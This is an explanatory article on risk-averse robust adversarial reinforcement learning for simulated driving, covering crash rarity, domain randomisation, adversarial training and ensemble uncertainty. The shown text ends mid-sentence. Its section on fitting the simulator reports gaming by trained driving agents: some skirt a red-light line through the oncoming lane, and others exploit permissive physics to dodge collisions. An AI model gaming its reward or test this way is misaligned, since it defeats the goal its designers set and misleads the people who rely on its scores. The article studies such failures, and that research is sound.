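# Risk-averse adversarial training against rare crashes in autonomous driving

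## Why a driving policy with a good average can still crash

Risk-averse robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARARL) is a method for training a simulated car to crash less often in situations that ordinary training seldom produces. It trains the driver against a learning opponent whose reward rises when the driver fails. Xinlei Pan and John Canny of the University of California, Berkeley, first described the method in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an extended abstract for a symposium on computer science in cars. Daniel Seita and Yang Gao joined them there for the full paper (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019), which appeared under the same title at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation.

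The method addresses two weaknesses of reinforcement learning. A policy can score well on average and still crash on rare occasions, and it can fit its simulator so closely that it fails when the physics change.

### Learning to drive from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and for driving this almost always happens in a simulator. At each time step the program receives a *state*, which describes the situation. The state may include the car's speed, the road edges and the positions of other vehicles, or it may simply be a camera image. The program then picks an *action*, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The simulator moves the scene forward, by a tenth of a second in some current systems, and returns a number called the *reward*. The rule that maps states to actions is called the *policy*, and for driving it is usually a neural network.

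*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a hand-written reward that gave them 0.25 points for each waypoint they reached. The penalty for hitting another vehicle was up to 1 + 0.1v points, where v is the speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the most heavily penalised drivers lost 2 points, the value of eight waypoints. For drivers with a high collision penalty, a crash also ended the trip, so they lost any reward they might have earned afterwards. Smaller terms covered red lights, harsh acceleration and position in the lane.

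The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the ways a trip might go. The *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A program with accurate Q-values for the best policy could drive by always picking the action with the highest Q-value.

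Deep Q-learning trains a neural network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), to estimate these values. When the car takes an action, earns a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, the network's estimate for that action should equal r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With a reward of 1, a best next value of 20 and γ = 0.99, the target is 20.8, so training raises an estimate of 18 slightly. A slowly updated copy of the network computes the next value, so that the target does not shift with every correction.

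Consecutive moments of a drive are similar, so training on them in order works poorly. The algorithm therefore stores past steps in a *replay buffer* and learns from random samples of it. It also needs to try actions that look bad at first, so it takes a random action some of the time. Pan and colleagues used a buffer of 100,000 steps and lowered the share of random actions from 100% to 2% over roughly the first half-million steps. They updated the network every four steps, using 32 stored steps each time. At that rate, if the oldest steps drop out first, the algorithm draws each step about eight times before replacing it, so a single unusual crash has little effect on what the network learns.

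Most current systems that drive from raw sensor data learn by copying human drivers instead, according to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026). Copying also has trouble with rare events, because many safety-critical interactions rarely appear in human driving logs. Reinforcement learning can generate those interactions. Its use in driving remains close to the approach the Berkeley group started from. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) examined around 100 papers that used the CARLA driving simulator and found that more than 80% relied on methods that, like DQN, learn without building a model of the physics.

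### What the average hides

For example, a fast policy might score 10 on a normal trip but crash once in 1,000 trips, scoring −1,000 on the trip with the crash. Its average score is (999 × 10 − 1,000) / 1,000 = 8.99. A careful policy might score 8.5 on every trip and never crash. Training that maximises expected return selects the fast policy, which is the correct choice under that objective.

Raising the penalty for a crash can make the safer policy score higher. With a penalty of 2,000, the fast policy averages 7.99, less than the safer one; the two break even at a penalty of 1,490. The preference for the safer car therefore depends on a number that a designer chose. Designers cannot simply choose an enormous penalty, because that could favor a car that avoids crashes by standing still. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a 2026 survey,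 warns that rewards with several competing goals are hard to tune and may produce brittle policies.

A higher penalty also doesn't help if no crash occurs in training. The fast policy has about a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of completing 1,000 trips without a crash. In that case its measured average is exactly 10, however large the penalty is.

Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call such cases "significant rare events": conditions with a low probability and a large effect on the return. Their example is a robot that misjudges its own position and stands much nearer to an obstacle than it should. Ordinary training samples conditions as often as they naturally occur, so it may settle on a poor policy without ever sampling the event that makes it poor. They propose choosing the simulator's conditions deliberately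 so that rare events occur more often, an idea that Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016) had already pursued in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*. The goal is still the best expected return, so even if better sampling revealed the fast policy's true average of 8.99, that policy would still be chosen over one averaging 8.5.

Real cars crash far less often than one trip in 1,000. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) calls this rarity, together with the number of variables in a traffic scene, the root cause of the field's safety problem. The rarity slows down testing as much as training.

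### Fitting the simulator too well

A policy may never crash in simulation only because of how the simulator is set up. Designers usually estimate physical quantities such as tyre grip and train the policy with those values fixed, so it doesn't learn to handle others. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) describes how the policy becomes overly specialised to the estimates and performs poorly when the real system differs, a problem machine learning researchers call overfitting.

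Sisask and colleagues' cars at first took sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage, until the researchers added a friction limit to the simulator. A red light in this simulator is a line across the lane that enters the junction, and some cars avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. When the researchers inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA, they attributed about 16% to this maneuver.

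Collision rates can mislead in the same way. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used type of simulator that lets a car go from full braking to full throttle within a tenth of a second. Policies trained there learn to escape collisions at the last moment by combining violent braking with hard steering. They conclude that the safety scores measure how permissive the simulator is. Their standard is what human drivers do and passengers accept, which is well within a car's physical limits. Some of those escapes might therefore work on a real road, but we can't tell how many from a low simulated collision rate.

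A test on ice shows how abruptly a good policy can fail. In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026) trained driving controllers and ran them on a race track in a detailed physics simulator. A controller trained only on asphalt completed the dry track with the smoothest steering in the comparison. When seven ice patches were added, it lost control on average 29.6% of the way round.

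The standard countermeasure is *domain randomisation*, in which the designer specifies a range for each uncertain quantity and the simulator draws new values at the start of each training episode. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied this to simulated images for a robot arm, in the hope that the network would handle real images as one more variation. The method often works. Sisask and colleagues found that their cars made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the strength of the steering and acceleration was randomised in training, by up to 10% either way. Gu and colleagues got a similar benefit from including ice in training. A controller trained with ice covered 83.4% of the icy track, against 40.4% for the same design trained without it. The results varied considerably over the ten runs, but a second design showed the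 same pattern, with 58.7% against 19.0%.

These successes also show the technique's limit, since the researchers knew to expect ice and included it. Sisask and colleagues drew friction coefficients between 0.7 and 1.3, far above the grip of a tyre on ice. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) states that the policy will cope if the chosen range covers the true dynamics.

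Randomising the simulator over wider ranges helps only in part. Suppose a crash requires grip, braking and sensor delay to all be in the worst twentieth of their ranges at once. Independent, uniform draws produce that combination once in 8,000 episodes on average. The theoretical guarantee is also weak. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), the known bound on the performance lost in moving from simulation to reality under uniform randomisation grows faster than the cube of the number of candidate simulators.

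A Q-value learned under randomisation is roughly the mean of the Q-values for all the sampled conditions. Even when the rare bad combination does turn up, many mild conditions can hide its effect, as the 999 good trips hid the crash. This is why Pan and colleagues argue that randomisation "only guards against common situations".

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports this failure in a remote-controlled race car. A controller trained with domain randomisation and a limit on unsafe behaviour stayed within the limit on average across the randomised simulations, but clearly exceeded it in five trials with the real car. A controller trained with the paper's own method, which adds a penalty wherever differently configured simulators predict different next states, stayed within the limit.

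### Three aims that are easy to confuse

"Safe" and "robust" can refer to quite different goals. A third policy, added to the fast and the careful one, makes the differences visible.

| Policy | Reward without a crash | Crashes | Average per trip | Worst trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 in 1,000 trips | 8.99 | −1,000 |
| Moderate | 8.8 | 1 in 100,000 trips | 8.79 | −1,000 |
| Careful | 8.5 | never | 8.50 | 8.5 |

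The fast policy is best if the aim is a good average. Only the careful policy has a good worst case. The worst case doesn't depend on how often crashes happen, so by that measure the moderate policy gains nothing from crashing a hundred times less often than the fast one. The moderate policy is best if the aim is the highest average with a limit on the probability of disaster, such as at most one crash in 10,000 trips. Conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, is a compromise between the average and the worst case.

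In the table, the worst case is the worst single trip. In robust control, it is usually the worst set of physical conditions, with returns still averaged over chance events under those conditions. A policy can therefore be robust in this sense, with an acceptable average return on the most slippery road considered, and still crash once in 1,000 trips on that road.

To keep the probability of disaster low, As and colleagues use a common formulation that maximises the expected return while keeping a separate expected cost below a fixed limit. If each crash has a cost of 1 and ends the trip, the undiscounted expected cost is the probability of a crash. The designer can then set the tolerable crash rate directly instead of guessing the penalty that would produce it.

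### The training loop in outline

RARARL grew out of RARL, a method introduced in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 paper by Lerrel Pinto and three co-authors. RARL treats errors in the simulator as extra forces on the system and trains an adversary to apply them. Pan and colleagues object that it optimises only the expected return, so the probability of a catastrophe matters only as far as it changes the average.

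Their version has two players who take turns controlling one car. The driver, or *protagonist*, receives the ordinary reward, and the *adversary* receives its negative. Each player has its own replay buffer and its own *ensemble*, a set of ten value estimates trained on different samples of that player's experience. On each turn, the algorithm looks up the value of each available action and measures the spread of the player's ten estimates for it. It subtracts a multiple of that spread from the protagonist's values and adds the same multiple to the adversary's. This steers the protagonist towards actions with a small spread and the adversary towards actions with a large one. After each action, the algorithm stores the result in that player's buffer, and every few steps it updates both ensembles.

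The disagreement among the estimates is a proxy for risk, not a measure of the worst case or the probability of a crash. It can help the protagonist avoid crashes only if the estimates disagree where crashes are likely.

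## An adversary that takes turns controlling the car

RARARL took its adversary from RARL, where it pushes on a robot instead of steering a car. In an example from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, a floor with more friction than the simulated one acts as an extra force against the motion of a walking robot's feet. A robot that stays upright under any push of a certain strength should therefore cope with many errors in the simulated physics, including ones its designers didn't anticipate.

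### Pushing a robot over

Pinto's group tried this on five simulated tasks and chose by hand where the adversary could push. In the simplest task, a cart balances a pole and the adversary pushes the centre of the pole. In others, it pushes the foot of a one-legged hopping robot or both feet of a two-legged walker. The group also considered giving the adversary the same actions as the protagonist, like a student and an instructor fighting over a car with two sets of controls, but called this the naive option. An adversary in a simulator can do things the protagonist can't, such as suddenly changing the friction.

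The two players have exactly opposed goals:

max over μ, min over ν: E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here μ is the protagonist's policy and ν is the adversary's. Both players act at every time step, and each reward depends on both actions. A pair of policies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. At an equilibrium, the protagonist's expected return is a guaranteed minimum because no other adversary with the same powers can lower it.

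Finding an equilibrium exactly takes too much computation for tasks like these, so RARL approximates it. The algorithm freezes the adversary and improves the protagonist for a while, then freezes the protagonist and improves the adversary, and repeats. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies this scheme to small unmanned aircraft.

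The adversary in the pole task learned to adapt its pushes to the state of the pole and cart. When the pole leaned, the adversary pushed it further over. When the pole was upright and the cart was moving fast, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. The cart could have countered a push the other way more easily, by slowing down.

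The group trained 50 policies per task from different starting points. RARL's policies generally earned more reward than ordinary ones when the robot's mass or the friction changed at test time, and on four of the tasks they also did better with no disturbance. The main setting is the adversary's maximum force. At zero, RARL is the same as ordinary training. As the maximum rises, the protagonist practises on worse outcomes, until the adversary is so strong that the protagonist can't do the task and learns nothing useful.

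### Two drivers, one set of controls

Pan and colleagues had the protagonist and the adversary take turns driving, each with full control of the car during its turn. Both players have the same nine actions, which combine steering left, straight or right with accelerating, coasting or braking. (The printed list includes braking to the right twice and omits braking to the left, presumably a misprint.) In the experiments, the protagonist drove for ten steps, then the adversary for one, and the cycle repeated.

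RARL's players act at the same time and take turns learning, whereas RARARL's players take turns acting, and the algorithm updates both every four steps.

Pan and colleagues wanted a stronger adversary because a single risky action may not endanger a car. Their method lets the adversary take several steps in a row, although they gave it only one.

The protagonist drives alone for the first 550,000 steps. When the researchers added the adversary at the start, the protagonist could not earn any reward. So they waited until the share of random actions had fallen to 2%, at step 500,000, and allowed another 50,000 steps for learning to settle.

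From then on the adversary has far less experience to learn from. It adds only one step in eleven to its own replay buffer, so filling the buffer's 100,000 steps would take 1.1 million steps of driving. Yet the printed algorithm updates both players equally often, making about 88 draws from each buffer for every eleven steps of driving. That is roughly nine draws per new step for the protagonist and 88 for the adversary.

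### Learning across the other player's turn

Each player stores only its own steps, so for the protagonist the adversary is effectively part of the physics. The protagonist acts, something happens to the car, and it regains control in a new state. The ordinary target for a Q-value, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), has to stretch over the steps in between. If the adversary takes n steps, the target becomes

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿrₙ + γⁿ⁺¹ max Q(s′, a′)

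where r₀ is the reward for the protagonist's own action, r₁ to rₙ are the rewards during the adversary's steps, and s′ is the state in which the protagonist regains control.

With n = 1, γ = 0.99, rewards of 0.5 and 0.4, and a best later value of 20, the target is 0.5 + 0.396 + 19.602, or about 20.5. If the adversary's step instead crashes the car, that step's reward is −2.5, the episode ends, and the target falls to 0.5 − 2.475, or about −2. The protagonist's action earned 0.5 in both cases, but after the crash, training lowers the value of that action. This teaches the protagonist not to hand over the car in a position where one bad action causes a crash.

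The adversary's target works the same way with the roles reversed, and covers its own step and the ten protagonist steps that follow. The adversary can therefore get credit for steering right even if the crash comes nine steps later, while the protagonist is still trying to recover.

The printed formula is unclear about when the longer target applies. The adversary moves only after the protagonist's tenth step, so the ordinary one-step target would be correct for the other nine. The formula is written as if the adversary moved after every protagonist step, and the pseudocode doesn't resolve this. A sensible program would use the longer target only at a handover. A program that followed the formula literally would need adversary rewards that don't exist for nine steps in ten, or for any of the first 550,000 steps. The adversary's printed target also has no minus signs, even though the adversary's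 reward is the negative of the protagonist's.

The network receives the last four camera frames but no step counter, so its input generally doesn't show whether the adversary moves next. The value it learns for an action therefore averages over positions in the cycle, and the adversary moves next in about one case in ten.

### Why random disturbances rarely cause a crash

A simpler design would replace every eleventh action with a random one. Pan and colleagues compared this design with their trained adversary in two image sequences from their racing simulator. The adversary forced the car to the right until it hit the wall, while random actions could not move it as far off its path. Their explanation is that a crash takes many deliberate steps in one direction.

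A rough calculation supports this. Suppose each intervention moves the car one unit left, one unit right or not at all, with equal probability, and the protagonist never corrects. After 100 interventions, random actions typically leave the car about 8 units from its line, while an adversary that always steers right leaves it 100 units away. The chance that five random interventions all move the car right is 1 in 243.

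The protagonist corrects the car's course between interventions, which further weakens random disturbances and makes the adversary's task harder than it looks from the number of interventions alone. At ten steps to one, five interventions are spread over 45 steps, and the protagonist controls 40 of them. Against a competent driver, the adversary has to find moments when the protagonist responds weakly or makes things worse, because pulling steadily to the right isn't enough. The driver in the image sequence was unprepared for this, since it was a plain DQN that had never trained with an adversary.

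### An adversary that acts with a fixed probability

Pan and colleagues offer no theory of their turn-taking game. The closest one is the *probabilistic action-robust Markov decision process*, which Tessler, Efroni and Mannor introduced the same year in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019). At each step, the agent's action is carried out with probability 1 − α, and an adversary picks the action instead with probability α. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return against the worst-case adversary.

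Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, studied the same problem with finite numbers of states and actions, and wrote the best achievable value of a state as

V(s) = (1 − α) max Q(s, a) + α min Q(s, b)

This is a weighted average of the best and the worst action. For example, let α be 1/11. Close to a wall, the best action might be worth 20 and the worst −35, which gives (10 × 20 − 35) / 11 = 15. In the middle of the road, the best might be worth 18 and the worst 7, which gives (10 × 18 + 7) / 11 = 17. A robust driver therefore prefers the middle of the road, whereas an ordinary driver would choose the position by the wall because its best action is worth more.

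Tessler and colleagues proved that the best policy in this setting can be deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. This isn't true of adversarial games in general. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always makes the same choice loses to anyone who notices. In the action-robust process, only one player's action takes effect at each step, so neither player gains by hiding its choice. The result suits RARARL because its protagonist picks the action with the highest value at test time.

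They also proved that the problem is a special case of robust control. The best policy against this adversary is also the best policy for the worst simulator in a certain set. Each simulator in the set follows the normal physics with weight 1 − α, and with weight α behaves as if some other policy were choosing the actions. The training therefore covers a car that occasionally swerves because of a faulty actuator, but generally not an icy road, because ice changes the result of every action and these simulators leave ten steps in eleven unchanged when α is 1/11. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't handle every kind of worst-case disturbance.

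RARARL's schedule gives the adversary one step in eleven, which corresponds to an α of about 0.09. The match isn't exact, because RARARL's schedule is fixed and the adversary never acts twice in a row. With independent draws at the same rate, a stretch of eleven steps contains two or more interventions about 26% of the time and none about 35% of the time. A policy that is safe on RARARL's schedule may therefore not have been trained to recover from two bad actions in quick succession.

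The guarantees also assume exact calculation. Tessler and colleagues proved that their basic algorithm converges to the equilibrium value, but they call the neural-network version a heuristic. Liu and colleagues' algorithm needs about as many training episodes as the theoretical minimum for ordinary reinforcement learning, so robustness requires almost no extra data. However, the number of episodes grows with the number of states, which is enormous for a driver that sees camera images.

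In experiments on a simulated hopping robot, Tessler and colleagues tested values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 and found the best results between 0.1 and 0.15. RARARL's 0.09 is just below that range, though the best range may be different for a car. Tessler and colleagues settled on α = 0.1, with ten updates of the agent for each update of the adversary. This ratio counts learning updates, so it matches RARARL's ratio of ten driving steps to one only by coincidence.

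When Tessler and colleagues used the same learning rule but didn't let the adversary act during training, most of the benefit disappeared, so the adversary has to actually take control, as it does in RARARL. Their method also did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole on a cart. One of their two suggested explanations is that too large an α prevents the agent from keeping the pole up.

### Overfitting to one opponent

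Training against an adversary can keep a policy from overfitting to one simulator, but the policy may overfit to the adversary instead. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that walks east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north. It then does badly in a south wind and may be unsteady in no wind.

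To test for this, they repeated the training with several random seeds and then had each agent face the adversaries from the other runs. Agents trained with a single adversary scored well against their own and very badly against the others. Agents trained with three adversaries, one picked at random for each episode, did well against nearly all the adversaries.

Vinitsky and colleagues also changed the friction of individual body parts in ways the agents had not seen in training. The table gives average rewards over ten training runs. The last column shows agents trained without an adversary, on randomised mass and friction.

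| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Randomised physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

A larger population helped the hopper a lot but barely helped the ant. On a separate set of changes to the hopper's overall mass and friction, a single adversary did slightly worse than none (1,094 against 1,182). This conflicts with the original RARL results, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the reason is that Pinto carefully chose where the adversary pushed. Vinitsky's adversary adds a small amount to every action. RARARL's adversary also does not target hand-picked weak points, so the less favourable result may be more relevant to it.

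Training with randomised physics did worst on the half-cheetah because the policy specialised in low-friction conditions and did worse in the others. Adversarial training avoided this failure, which gives some support to Pan and colleagues' criticism of randomisation.

RARARL can still overfit to its adversary despite the proof that a deterministic policy can be optimal. The proof concerns the best policy against every possible adversary, but RARARL trains against only one. If that adversary always steers right near the wall, a protagonist that habitually steers left will look robust. The adversary can adapt in turn, but only as quickly as its limited experience allows.

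Adding more adversaries only partly solves the problem. On the hopper, robustness improved with up to three adversaries and then began to fall, possibly because each one got a smaller share of a fixed amount of training. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that such populations often need more computing time and remain sensitive to how the adversaries are tuned. Vinitsky and colleagues reported no extra running time, since a computer can process all the adversaries together, but they ran out of memory at eleven.

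Overfitting remains a problem in recent driving research. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), whose adversaries control other vehicles, found that existing methods often did well against their own attacks but worse against unfamiliar ones. The gap between training and test results narrowed when the adversary kept searching for new kinds of failure.

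*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defences and tested them against one attack in 432 configurations. Configurations that worked against one defence often failed against another, so the paper's main tests used more than 2,300 attackers for each agent. By that standard, good results against one trained adversary are weak evidence of robustness.

### When the two players destabilise each other

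Both players learn at once, so each faces an opponent that keeps changing. A famous failure of this kind needs no neural network. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied RARL's alternating updates to linear systems, the simplest standard case in control theory. In one of their examples, the state is a single number, and at each step it is multiplied by

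2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L

where K is the protagonist's setting and L the adversary's. The system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The protagonist starts at K = −4.6 and the adversary at L = 0, which gives a factor of 0.63, so any deviation dies out quickly. The algorithm then freezes K and improves the adversary. L keeps rising, because no best value exists for it. Once L passes about 2.5 the factor exceeds 1 and the state grows without limit.

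The system can become unstable even from a better starting point. At K = −6.6, the adversary does have a best response, L = −2.56, and the system is still stable. But when the algorithm freezes that adversary and improves the protagonist for long enough, the system becomes unstable, however small the updates are. The objective penalizes the adversary for the force it uses, so a protagonist facing a frozen adversary can gain by letting the state grow, which increases the adversary's penalty.

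Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to start the protagonist from a setting that already withstands the worst adversary, then update it in small steps, computing the adversary's full best response before each one. They proved that this method reaches the equilibrium and keeps the system stable throughout.

After 550,000 steps of driving alone, RARARL's driver meets only a weaker condition. Like the protagonist at K = −4.6, it can handle an undisturbed track but cannot yet withstand an adversary. The comparison is limited because the adversary in the linear example can push without limit, while RARARL's has only nine actions and controls one step in eleven. Even so, the researchers saw training fail when the adversary started too early.

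Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, explain that the adversary gets ahead so easily because, in systems that are hard to stabilise, learning to disrupt is easier than learning to control. They add a constraint to keep the system stable during training. Tessler and colleagues saw a similar effect: performance fell when they gave the adversary more updates, although in theory it should not matter which player gets more. The protagonist also got fewer updates in that test, which may explain part of the drop.

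Using more value estimates can also steady training. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each player an ensemble, as RARARL does, but mainly to average out errors caused by the changing opponent. Early in training, it favours actions on which the estimates disagree, to encourage exploration, and later it becomes more cautious. On simulated robots, it outperformed earlier adversarial methods in reward and stability. RARARL's ensemble may also have steadied training, whether or not it helped as a measure of risk.

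### Weaker adversaries, or none

Some recent methods do not use a second player. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) train an additional value estimate that assumes the worst small change to every future action, and they calculate that change directly from the estimate. They then train the policy to improve its ordinary value and its worst-case value at the same time.

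Their comparison shows that a trained adversary can greatly reduce performance. On the half-cheetah with no disturbance, ordinary training scored 9,745, the new method 12,088, and Tessler and colleagues' approach only 1,461. That approach did much better on the hopper, where it scored 2,865 against 3,155 for ordinary training and held up better under most attacks. The low scores come from a rival group's runs of Tessler and colleagues' method, so better tuning might have raised them. They are still hard to reconcile with their finding that adversarial training usually improves performance even without disturbances.

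Finding the worst action would be even simpler for RARARL's car, which has nine actions, because a program could pick the one with the lowest Q-value. But a driver that rarely takes terrible actions has little data about them, so their Q-values may be badly wrong. A separate adversary supplies data about those actions.

Other researchers keep the adversary and limit its strength. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground an agent can recover from a strong disturbance, but on the bridge the same disturbance makes crossing impossible, and the agent learns nothing from it. Their adversary therefore adjusts its strength in each state so that the agent can still achieve a set share of the possible reward. RARARL's adversary, by contrast, has the same full control whether the car is in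 the middle of the road or beside a wall. On the half-cheetah, agents trained at one fixed attack strength were robust mainly at that strength, while those trained against the adjustable adversary did well across the whole range. The tests covered only attacks on the agent's observations, not on its actions.

The most direct challenge to RARARL is *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the group that developed UACER. Its method penalises the adversary when the protagonist is already in a dangerous state, which for a walking robot means that its body is low or tilted. Experiments on a simulated walker compared adversaries that eased off in such states, attacked harder, or ignored the danger. Easing off gave clearly the highest rewards and the least variation between runs, while attacking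 harder severely destabilised training.

This is nearly the reverse of RARARL, whose adversary seeks out risk, although RARARL measures risk by disagreement between value estimates rather than by the robot's posture. The 2026 method also penalises disagreement between its two value estimates as a source of instability, and so suppresses the signal that RARARL relies on. The comparison of the three adversaries measured a walking robot's rewards over five runs, so it does not show whether a driver that meets fewer near-crashes in training would crash less often on the road.

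## Estimating uncertainty with an ensemble of value estimates

RARARL treats an action as risky when a player's ten value estimates disagree about it. The estimates come from ten small output layers, called *heads*, attached to one large neural network. How the heads can disagree depends on how much of the network they share and which experience each learns from.

### Ten heads on one network

The input is the last four camera frames. Each frame has 84 × 84 pixels in three colours, so together they form a block of 84 × 84 × 12 numbers. Three convolutional layers slide small filters across the images to pick out local patterns, such as edges, and reduce the block to 3,136 numbers. A dense layer, in which every output depends on every input, condenses these to 512 *features*. Each of the ten heads is another dense layer that computes nine Q-values, one per action, from the same 512 features.

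Pan and colleagues then compute the mean of the k = 10 Q-values for an action, and their variance:

Q̄(s, a) = (1/k) Σ Qᵢ(s, a)

Var(s, a) = (1/k) Σ (Qᵢ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a))²

If five heads value an action at 19 and five at 21, the mean is 20 and the variance is 1. If nine heads value it at 20 and one at 0, the mean is 18 and the variance is 36, so a single outlying head can dominate the variance. Ten heads also give only a rough estimate of the variance. If their values were independent draws from a normal distribution, the typical error would be almost half the true variance. Pan's group chose ten because more heads would have made training too slow.

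During training, a player selects its actions for a whole episode using one randomly chosen head. At test time, it uses the mean of all ten. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced this method as a way to explore. An agent that explores by taking occasional random actions rarely carries out a long plan. With Bootstrapped DQN, a head that overvalues the right-hand side of the road keeps the car there for the whole episode, and training on the outcome corrects the estimate.

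Osband's group also suggested that disagreement between heads could matter in applications where a poorly understood action is dangerous, and RARARL uses it this way. In the group's own Atari experiments, however, the heads agreed on the best action at clearly crucial moments and differed at less important ones. This observation is about which action each head preferred rather than how highly it valued each action, but it is still a concern because a measure of risk should not be low when the stakes are high.

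RARARL's heads share more layers than those of Bootstrapped DQN, where the network splits right after the convolutional layers and each head has its own 512-unit layer. With nine actions, each Bootstrapped DQN head has about 1.6 million weights of its own, compared with 4,608 for a RARARL head. Osband and colleagues note that sharing layers saves computing time but makes the heads less diverse. Because RARARL's heads also share the 512-unit layer, if two scenes produce the same 512 features, each head gives both scenes the same values, and the variance across the ten heads is the same too. A network trained on dry asphalt might produce nearly the same features for an image of ice, and the heads would then disagree no more about the ice than about the asphalt.

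### Masks that decide what each head learns

The heads start from different random weights. They can also learn from different data, because a *mask* of random numbers sets how strongly each head learns from each stored step. This is based on the *bootstrap*, a statistical method for estimating how much a result depends on the particular data used. One draws N observations at random with replacement from the original N, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. On average, a resample omits about 37% of the observations, includes another 37% once, and includes the rest more than once. For large N, the number of times each observation appears follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so drawing the mask values from that distribution, separately for each head and step, imitates a resample.

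Bootstrapped DQN draws a mask for each step when it adds the step to the replay buffer, and stores the two together. If the mask includes or excludes each head by a coin flip, half of the heads on average never learn from a given crash, however often the algorithm replays it. Those heads keep assigning higher values than the others to the actions that led to the crash, and RARARL measures this disagreement.

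RARARL draws new masks at every update. A head that skips the crash in one update may learn from it in the next, so with enough replays every head learns from all the data. How quickly this happens is unclear. The paper gives a Poisson rate of 0.03 and also states that each update uses "5 models". The pseudocode draws one random number per head, and at a rate of 0.03 about 74% of updates would then change no head. The text describes a separate number for every pairing of a head with one of the 32 sampled steps, in which case about six heads would learn in each update, close to the stated five.

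The readings give very different chances that a particular head never learns from a particular crash. With about eight draws for each of the protagonist's steps, the chances are as follows.

| Mask | Chance that a head never learns from the crash |
|---|---|
| Coin flip, stored with the step | 50% |
| New at each update, five of ten heads | 2% |
| New at each update, rate 0.03 | 79% |

If five of the ten heads learn from each batch, the heads get almost the same experience and differ mainly in their starting weights. At a rate of 0.03, their experience differs more than it would with stored coin flips, but each head learns from only about one sampled step per update. The adversary has fewer steps to sample from, so each is drawn about 88 times. Even at the 0.03 rate, the chance that a given head never learns from a given step therefore falls to about 7%.

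Different starting weights may be enough for an ensemble to score well. Osband and colleagues found that their Atari results hardly depended on the masks, and in the main experiments they let every head learn from every step. *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (2017) confirms that the heads in those runs differed only in their initial weights. In driving research, *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) also relies on random initial weights for diversity, without resampling, but notes that resampling could strengthen the signal. However, a good game score is weak evidence that disagreement between the heads is a good measure of uncertainty. When Osband's group fitted a curve to noisy data, where the estimated uncertainty can be compared with the truth, they needed resampling to get meaningful estimates.

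The heads' targets also matter, because danger on a road usually lies several steps ahead. Suppose half of the heads value the next bend at 10 and half at 20. If each head learns from its own estimate, the heads will also disagree about the straight before the bend. If they all learn from the average, 15, they will learn to agree about the straight, even though its value depends on a bend they know little about. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that uncertainty about the earlier state can vanish in this way even when the uncertainty about the later state is exactly right. Bootstrapped DQN gives each head its own target. RARARL's printed formula has one target function and no index for the head, so it fits either design.

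### Known dangers and unknown ones

A driver can be unsure about the outcome of an action for two reasons. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks with experience. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, such as whether a car will emerge from behind a building, and no amount of experience removes it. The law of total variance separates the two:

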